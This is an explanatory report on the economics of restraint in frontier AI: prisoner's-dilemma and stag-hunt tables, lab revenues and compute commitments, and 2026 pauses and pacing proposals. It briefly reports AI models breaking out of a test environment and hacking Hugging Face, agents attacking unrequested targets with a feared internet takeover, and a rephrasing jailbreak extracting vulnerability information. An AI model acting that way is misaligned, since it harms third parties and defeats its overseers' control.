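# Economic incentives, national competitiveness and restraint in frontier AI research

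## Frontier AI, national competitiveness and what restraint would mean

Frontier AI research aims to produce AI models more capable than any that exist. A few companies do it because they expect large profits, and governments back them because they expect growth, exports and power. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement signed in July 2026 by more than a thousand employees of these companies, says that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research and that society may need the option to buy time. It also says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need.

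The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the list later grew to 1,386. It includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, estimated that they made up about 4% of the companies' staff, with senior people heavily over-represented. The statement is good evidence that leading figures at rival firms see the same problem, but weaker evidence of how strong the pressure is,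 since a company that would rather not slow down also has a reason to say that it can't.

### The labs, the states and the work

People in the field call the companies that train frontier models "labs". The largest labs differ from the rest in how much compute they have, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. The research group Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the AI labs inside Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers, and estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

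The United States and China are the most important states in frontier AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that about 72% of the compute installed since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China. The US lead is shorter than those shares suggest. Amodei estimates that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Governments treat such leads as a matter of national competitiveness, meaning a country's ability to win income, markets and strategic advantage against other countries. Economists dispute how useful the concept is.

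Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). The final training run takes only a small share of the research compute at the three companies Epoch AI examined. Frontier companies use much of the rest for experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. Companies further behind can skip many of these experiments by learning from the leaders.

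Selling access to a finished model is a separate business from frontier research, with its own computing costs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. A bank or hospital that uses an existing model does no frontier research at all. So a lab that stopped its research tomorrow would still have products to sell, at least until rivals released better ones, and its customers would keep whatever benefits they get from those products. Research and use are harder to separate inside the labs, because they use their own models to build the next ones. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.

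### What each kind of restraint would stop

Restraint is any deliberate choice by a lab or country to develop frontier AI more slowly than it could. It is unilateral when rivals remain free to continue at their own pace, whereas a common rule binds every competitor.

A pause stops frontier research for a time, while pacing deliberately slows it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model both on one scale, where each firm picks a speed from zero (a pause) to one (an all-out race). In their framework, a pause leaves existing AI models in place, so if those are already more capable than safety methods can handle, the danger persists until safety research catches up.

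People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether to pause AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China, reasoning that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower work.

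Pacing requires a way to measure speed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed using the share of a lab's compute that goes to capability research, also called frontier research. In their worked example, a lab that isn't pacing spends 66% of its compute this way. A lab that is pacing spends 20% this way and 51% on serving customers, so its chips stay in use and many of them still bring in revenue.

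A waiting period is a narrower restraint that bars a lab from using a new model to improve later ones for a set time after training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day period in November 2026. Such a rule need not stop sales or training, and researchers can keep working with the previous model. It delays the use of each new model in developing the next, so its effect depends on how much the new model would have sped up the research.

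Withholding a release keeps a model from customers but leaves the lab free to use it. In mid-2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of another, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Such measures reduce misuse by outsiders and cost the lab revenue, but they do little about accidents during development. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

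A compute limit forbids training runs above a certain size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the mechanisms for enforcing one a "Compute Pause Button". That name overstates their effect because, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out, better training data and algorithms would still improve models under the cap. For that reason, the regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) combines the cap with chip tracking, hardware monitoring and restrictions on research that would raise general capabilities. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets its limit in computing operations because they are fairly easy to define and measure, although its drafters would have preferred to limit what the trained system can do.

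OpenAI's leaders have proposed a limit of that second sort. Under their plan, labs would agree on ceilings for capability and have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

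### Two labs and two tables

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. Rapid AI development plausibly creates a large one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that a catastrophe from a badly controlled system would harm everyone, regardless of who built it. A lab deciding how fast to move therefore has reason to weigh all of its own gain but only the part of the danger that it would bear itself.

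The example below shows how that can trap both sides. Two labs each choose once between slowing down and racing. The payoffs are invented. Lab A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both labs are slowing, each gets 3, and Lab A can get 4 by switching to racing. If B is already racing, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Whatever B does, racing raises A's payoff by 1 and lowers B's by 3. B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing its choice alone. It is the only one in this table, although both labs would be better off if both slowed. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same ordering of payoffs to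 set out the case for racing, and Axios applied the name to the labs' position in July 2026.

Good information alone does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by racing even with proof that B is slowing. The payoffs have to change. A common rule that fined any lab 1.5 for racing would change them enough. The payoff from racing would fall to 2.5 against a slow rival and −0.5 against a fast one, so slowing would be the better choice in both cases.

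Now leave out the fine and change one number. The lab that races alone gets 2 instead of 4.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and only 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is now stable without any penalty. Mutual racing is also stable, because a lab that slows alone still gets 0. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, which *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes as a choice between trust and a sure gain. In that paper's simulations, most pairings of players settled on the better outcome, but some got stuck on the worse one.

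A's choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is therefore worth more once *p* exceeds one half. If racing while B slows were worth 2.8, A would need to be about 83% sure that B would slow. Inspections that make each lab more confident that the other will slow can therefore be enough to sustain restraint in this game, but not in the first.

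The payoff for racing alone could fall below the payoff for mutual restraint in at least two ways. The prize (the extra profit or power that goes to whoever leads) might be smaller than it looks, because rivals copy the leader or arrive soon after. Or the danger might fall on the racer too. Suppose a lab would get 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. If it sees more than a one-in-four chance that racing alone ends in a disaster that leaves it with nothing, it expects less from racing than from restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, uses a formal model to derive conditions under which self-interest leads countries to a moratorium.

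Much of the argument over restraint depends on which table AI resembles, and Anthropic's June paper contains support for both. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as a lab in the second table would. But the paper also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, as in the first table. Anthropic's stated intention doesn't establish which table applies, since a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to believe that it will reciprocate.

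Some people would reject both tables, because both assume that the labs do better by slowing together than by racing together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from a game without that assumption. In each round, two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each, and two who both develop safely get 1 each. Without a risk of disaster, they gain nothing from mutual restraint, and game theorists call such a game a Deadlock. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. The safe players do better once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%. Someone who puts the danger well below such a threshold sees no coordination problem to solve, and will expect a common rule to only make the labs worse off.

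### Profit, delayed benefits and fear of a rival

Opponents of restraint give three reasons that are easy to confuse. One way to separate them is to ask which would still apply if every rival slowed down by the same amount.

Joint restraint would remove only part of the profit motive for moving fast. No lab would lose customers to a faster competitor, but the income from better models would still come later, and many investors have already paid for it. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Profit can also be a reason to support a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before its June paper. A lab's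 support for joint restraint therefore does not prove that it expects to lose money from it.

The objection to restraint still applies in full to the public benefits of AI. If better models would speed up medical research, a slowdown delays treatments whether one lab slows or all of them do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who defends a slowdown has to weigh such losses against the reduction in risk. *Against racing to AGI* lists a related argument for speed, that researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to make AI safe. If so, slowing frontier research also slows safety research.

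Fear of a rival stops being an objection to restraint if a rule covers the rival and each side can check that the other is complying. Labs fear less cautious competitors and governments fear other states, so a rule that bound only American labs would ease OpenAI's worry about Anthropic but not the US government's worry about China.

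## How expected profits pay for frontier research

Investors fund much of today's frontier research because they expect profits that the labs have yet to make. A better model brings in revenue, and growing revenue raises the lab's valuation, which is the price that investors put on the whole company. A lab with a high valuation can raise billions by selling a small stake, and it spends the money on compute to train the next model.

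Investors keep funding frontier research only while they expect the next model to earn more than the last one. A lab that slows down puts that expectation at risk, and it still has to pay for the compute it has ordered.

### From revenue to the next model

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic was smaller but has grown faster. It earned $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

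The table below compares Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue comes from its stock market filings, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers in detail. OpenAI gave its figures to investors, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gathers them from press reports. The figures for annualised revenue, which is what a lab would earn in a year at its current pace, are from Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

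| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 15% | −109% |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |

The revenue figures overstate Anthropic's advantage because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Operating margin is the profit from running the business as a share of revenue, and the adjusted version excludes some costs, such as pay in shares. Without those costs, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

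ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as its valuation rose, so did the amount it had to record as owing on them. Its operating results without the adjustments are much more meaningful. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

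Better models probably account for much of the revenue growth, but it's hard to isolate their effect. According to Dina's summary, Bloomberg credited OpenAI's strong third quarter to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). OpenAI made all three changes at about the same time.

Investors have responded to the growth by buying shares in some of the largest sales in history. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November raised a record $81.3 billion, and its shares rose enough on the first day to value the company briefly at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

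The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at more than $1.4 trillion, so the company raised its $81.3 billion by selling roughly 6% of itself. At half the valuation, it would have had to sell about 12% to raise the same amount. The valuation was also about 17 times Anthropic's annualised revenue, so investors were paying mainly for expected growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had estimated its total addressable market, the most that all sellers together could earn, at $30 trillion.

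Compute is the labs' largest purchase. It took $8.95 billion of Anthropic's $17 billion in operating expenses in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports OpenAI's total spending for 2025. OpenAI's audited accounts list $19.18 billion of that as research and development, according to the summary in *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026). OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of this to Microsoft. These sums cover far more than the final training runs.

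The labs rent most of their compute from companies that build data centres on a much larger scale. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year: about $220 billion by Amazon, $195 to $205 billion by Google, $170 billion by Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion by Meta. These totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. In October, Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

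Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. Spending has reached record levels while the growth rate of new compute has fallen, as one would expect when the base gets larger.

### Why a delay is expensive

A lab has to order compute long before it knows what its next model will earn. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) breaks the total down. About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and Anthropic expects nearly half of the total to fall due before the end of 2030. That averages about $100 billion a year, which is more than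 Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. Roughly $213.8 billion relates to deals that include a right to terminate or depend on conditions not yet met, while the remaining three quarters of the total is much harder to get out of.

Labs sign such long contracts partly because short ones cost more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and says in its filing that this costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year deals. The company gives this as a main reason its second-quarter profit turned into a loss. Compute is also scarce, and Anthropic has at times wanted more than cloud providers would sell it. Short contracts would better suit a lab that might want to slow down next year, but it would pay more for them and might not get the capacity at all.

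Anthropic's infrastructure contracts can require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use, but its customers have made no matching commitment. Usage-based sales brought in 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of those customers can leave or cut back whenever they like. One equipment lease costs about $125.2 billion over five years, which Anthropic owes whether or not a new model is ready. In equal instalments, that would be about $2.1 billion a month.

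The chips also lose value as better ones arrive. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, largely because of newer chips. An owner with 10% of that capacity at the start of the year who bought no more chips would have had about 2% at the end. The companies that rented chips to Anthropic used to bear most of this risk. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to buy some of the chips itself.

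A finished model loses value as rivals catch up. American rivals are usually only a few months behind, so a lab can charge extra for having the best model only for a short time. In June 2026, Axios warned in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting". Once rivals match a model, its price falls quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Revenue can still rise, because customers often respond to lower prices by buying more or moving to a better model. But a lab with no better model to sell has to compete on price.

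These fixed costs magnify the effect of a delay. In a hypothetical example, a lab owes $40 billion a year for compute. Its annualised revenue is $40 billion at the start of the year, and it expects a new model to raise that steadily to $80 billion by the end. It would then earn $60 billion over the year and have $20 billion left after paying for compute.

Now suppose the growth starts six months late. In the first half of the year, the lab earns $20 billion, a pace of $40 billion a year. In the second half, the pace rises from $40 billion to $60 billion, and the lab earns another $25 billion. Revenue for the year is $45 billion, and the surplus over compute is $5 billion. The delay cuts revenue by a quarter and the surplus by three quarters. A delay of six weeks would cut the surplus by about $4.3 billion.

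The effect on the valuation could be much larger. The delayed lab ends the year with annualised revenue of $60 billion instead of $80 billion. If investors value the lab at 17 times annualised revenue, as they did with Anthropic, its valuation is $340 billion lower, a drop of more than twenty times the lost revenue. A drop that large would be justified only if the lab never recovered the lost growth. An investor who expected the same growth six months later, and wanted a return of 10% a year, would pay only about 5% less. Most of the cost of a delay therefore depends on whether rivals use the time to take the lab's customers.

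The example leaves out staff and other costs, and it assumes that sales of the old model hold steady, when they might fall as rivals improve. On the other hand, a lab that slows its research can use the spare chips to serve more customers, if there is demand.

Anthropic could survive a much worse year than this one. Tully reports that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the IPO. That cash and the IPO proceeds would cover almost three years of compute payments at the level due over the next twelve months, even with no revenue. OpenAI is less secure because it was still losing more than it earned in the third quarter of 2026, and it is seeking up to $20 billion more from investors before an IPO planned for the first half of 2027. So the financial pressure on Anthropic comes from what investors expect of it in later years, while OpenAI also needs their money to pay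 its current bills.

### How suppliers and lenders come to depend on the labs

Some of the labs' largest investors are also their suppliers. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that $15 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May came from large cloud providers under earlier commitments, including $5 billion from Amazon. A group of technology companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to put $26 billion into the IPO, nearly a third of the total raised. All four sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic.

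Critics call such deals circular. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of the lab, although no outside customer has paid anything. The deal can still make sense, because a supplier that believes in a lab has good reason to help it grow. But if the lab fails, the supplier loses both future sales and the value of its shares. OpenAI's accounts show that it paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, more than its entire revenue for the year, so investors' money must have covered part of the bill.

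Circular financing cannot explain most of Anthropic's growth in 2026. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September. In the first half of the year, the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, although it says the timing of payments helped.

Borrowing brings in companies and lenders that hold no shares in a lab. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The leasing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom, a chip company, guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the leasing company would have to find another tenant for the chips or fall behind on its loans. The lenders could then turn to Broadcom for the guaranteed $29 billion, but not for the remaining $6 billion.

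Other contracts commit land and electricity for much longer than a generation of chips lasts. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has signed a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky, which it will deliver during 2027 and 2028. Failing to meet the terms of one contract can also put a company in default on others. Anthropic warns that this could happen if it failed to meet certain obligations, and that it could lose access to resources it needs.

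Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, and Google holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion while running a frontier lab of its own. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic slowed down, Google's lab might win some of its customers, but Google could also lose cloud revenue and its stake could fall in value. Either side can cancel the SpaceX contract with ninety days' notice, which makes it much more flexible than most of the other contracts but also means Anthropic could lose the capacity if SpaceX wanted it back.

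Because so many companies have borrowed, borrowing costs matter even to those with no doubts about AI. Before Anthropic's IPO, investors worried that rising interest rates would make debt unaffordable for several data-centre developers and smaller cloud companies. These firms lack the large profits from other businesses that let Amazon or Google absorb a bad year.

### Whether the spending can pay for itself

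A rough calculation shows why many people doubt that AI revenue can cover the spending on data centres. Suppose that the equipment and buildings Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for in 2026, at a total of about $730 billion, last five years on average. The four companies would need to earn back about $146 billion a year on that spending, before paying for electricity or staff or making any profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have combined annualised revenue of about $131 billion, and only part of that goes to the companies that own the data centres. If the four companies spend as much again in each of the next four years, the annual sum they have to recover rises to $730 billion.

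The comparison leaves out a good deal of income, because the four companies have many other cloud customers and use AI in their own products. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong cloud growth at Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, in October 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes demand for AI as "hot" and spending on it as "monstrous". The calculation still gives an idea of how much revenue would have to grow to justify the spending, since today's revenue would not.

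Much therefore depends on how long revenue keeps growing, and recent growth differs between the two largest independent labs. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. Anthropic says in its prospectus that growth will slow further, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). Even so, growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, and in October Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by another $10 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not change between the end of September and the end of November, and its latest quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

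Anthropic's revenue for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This is strong evidence that customers will pay more than the computing costs, at least for the model they currently prefer. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because some of those customers may have come from rivals that had already built capacity to serve them.

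Investors seem undecided. Altman said in the week of Anthropic's IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Yet on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, worries about AI pushed the main US stock indexes to their lowest in seven months. By the start of December, OpenAI was seeking less money, at a lower valuation, than it had in September. An investor can believe that AI will be very profitable and still doubt that a particular lab will make the profits.

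### What a fall in investment would do to research

If investors lost confidence, research would slow at some labs without anyone deciding to restrain it. The clearest case is OpenAI, which would have had to cut more than half of its adjusted operating costs to break even on its third-quarter revenue. Research and development was its largest expense in 2025, and it could cut research without turning away existing customers. But it would be reluctant to do so, because a lab that stops improving its models soon has to compete on price.

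Other labs could carry on for longer if investment fell. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered all of its computing costs and left about $7 billion for everything else. Google and Meta can pay for research from their advertising profits, though even Google announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. A fall in investment would probably leave fewer labs at the frontier and put the richest ones in a stronger position.

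Existing compute would stay in use too. A lab that has to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it has a strong reason to use it. If a data-centre company went bankrupt, its creditors would sell or rent out the chips, and a surviving lab could get them cheaply. New data centres would keep opening for a year or two, because developers have already signed contracts and started building. The effect on research would therefore be delayed. Slower growth in compute also need not mean slow progress. Growth in the computing power of new AI chips has fallen by more than half since 2023, and models have kept improving quickly.

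Such a slowdown would also be a poor substitute for deliberate restraint. It would start when investors lost confidence, which might have nothing to do with how dangerous the models were, and end when funding returned. Labs that were short of cash might cut safety research along with everything else, or release models earlier to bring in revenue. Karpf describes the industry as already racing to win market share and attract investors, and a shortage of capital could intensify that race.

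The effect on labs would depend on why investors left. If rising interest rates drove them away, leading would look as profitable as before, and labs would compete harder for the remaining money. If they left because even the best models earned too little, leading would be less profitable, and a lab would give up less by slowing down.

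## What a lab loses by slowing down alone

A lab that slows down while its rivals carry on risks losing customers, researchers, investors and influence over the rules for AI. A share price can fall within minutes of an announcement and customers can leave within weeks, but a lab might take a year to notice that the best researchers have stopped applying. Events in 2026 give some evidence of how large these losses are. Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down briefly, and a government order left Anthropic without its newest models for almost three weeks.

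### How quickly customers leave

Ramp, an expense-management company, publishes a monthly index of which AI companies its business clients pay. In April 2026, the share paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points to 34.4%, while the share paying OpenAI fell by 2.9 points to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). This was a net loss of about one in twelve of OpenAI's paying businesses in a month. At that rate, OpenAI would have lost 40% of them in six months, but by July its share had risen to 39.7%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

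The index counts every business that pays any amount, and a business can pay both companies. It therefore doesn't register when a customer keeps both subscriptions but moves most of its work from one lab to the other. It also can't isolate the effect of better models. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* pointed out that Anthropic's users were complaining of frequent outages when it overtook OpenAI, yet it still gained customers.

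A new model can bring in money quickly. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes a press report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had jumped 35% partway through the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, after it launched GPT-5.6 in July. A lab with nothing to release in those weeks would have missed such a gain, even if it kept all its customers.

Having the best model seems to matter less. According to Ramp, Anthropic's Fable 5 was both the most capable and the most expensive model on the market in July. It made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text labs charge for) that Ramp's clients bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending there. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost half as much and made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that Fable's extra performance was not worth the price to most businesses.

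A lab could probably lose first place and keep most of its sales, as long as its cheaper models stayed competitive. But those models also depend on recent research. Anthropic released Opus 5, from its cheaper range, late that month.

### Nineteen days without the newest models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide. Media reports traced the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to give information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House.

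Accounts differ on how long the models were unavailable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives the shortest figure, while others say about twenty days. The order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after it disappeared. Newsday reported that Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations the government had approved, so most customers were without it for longer. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout.

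After the order, the forecasting company FutureSearch updated its predictions for Anthropic's finances in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Its median forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but its estimate of the chance of a stock market listing before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. Before the order, FutureSearch had given a one-in-ten chance that Anthropic would be worth less than $750 billion three months after listing. That threshold fell to $627 billion after the order and recovered only to about $720 billion once the order ended, because investors had learned that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product at short notice.

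Those are one company's judgements, but the sales figures also show little harm. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%, and reached 43.8% in August. Anthropic's total revenue also kept growing quickly that quarter. But Ramp's index covers American businesses, so it would not show whether foreign customers were switching to models from their own countries, a worry Fortune had raised.

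One reason for caution is that the two models had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on them. Businesses bought little of Fable 5 even after it returned. FutureSearch also notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming tool, ran on older models that the order did not affect. Most importantly, Anthropic lost sales time but not its technical position. On 1 July it still had the most capable model on the market, whereas a lab that had stopped its research for nineteen days would have been up to nineteen days further behind.

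### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face hack was closer to real restraint. The company paused training for two weeks and tightened its security, as Kahn (2026) reported in August. The pause did not visibly hurt OpenAI's sales, which were growing fast that quarter because of GPT-5.6.

But a pause in training wouldn't reduce sales straight away. A lab earns nothing from a model until its release, so two weeks lost in the summer would show up months later, as a slightly later launch. OpenAI's revenue growth stalled in the autumn, but there is no good way to tell whether the pause contributed. Rivals' releases and OpenAI's price cuts could easily have mattered more.

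Anthropic also made temporary changes to its pace that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September 2026 that such changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought the companies had still not used the time to set up serious preventative controls.

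### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for deliberately slowing the improvement of AI models. One was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because labs were using AI to build its successors.

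The essay proposed three steps. Each lab would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, labs in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and left the other two to joint action. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests he expected a lab that slowed down alone to lose some of that advantage.

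Two months later, Anthropic went a little further by itself. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

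Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Those people could have worked on improving the next model, so reassigning them may turn out to be a larger sacrifice than the six weeks.

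### How much progress the November steps give up

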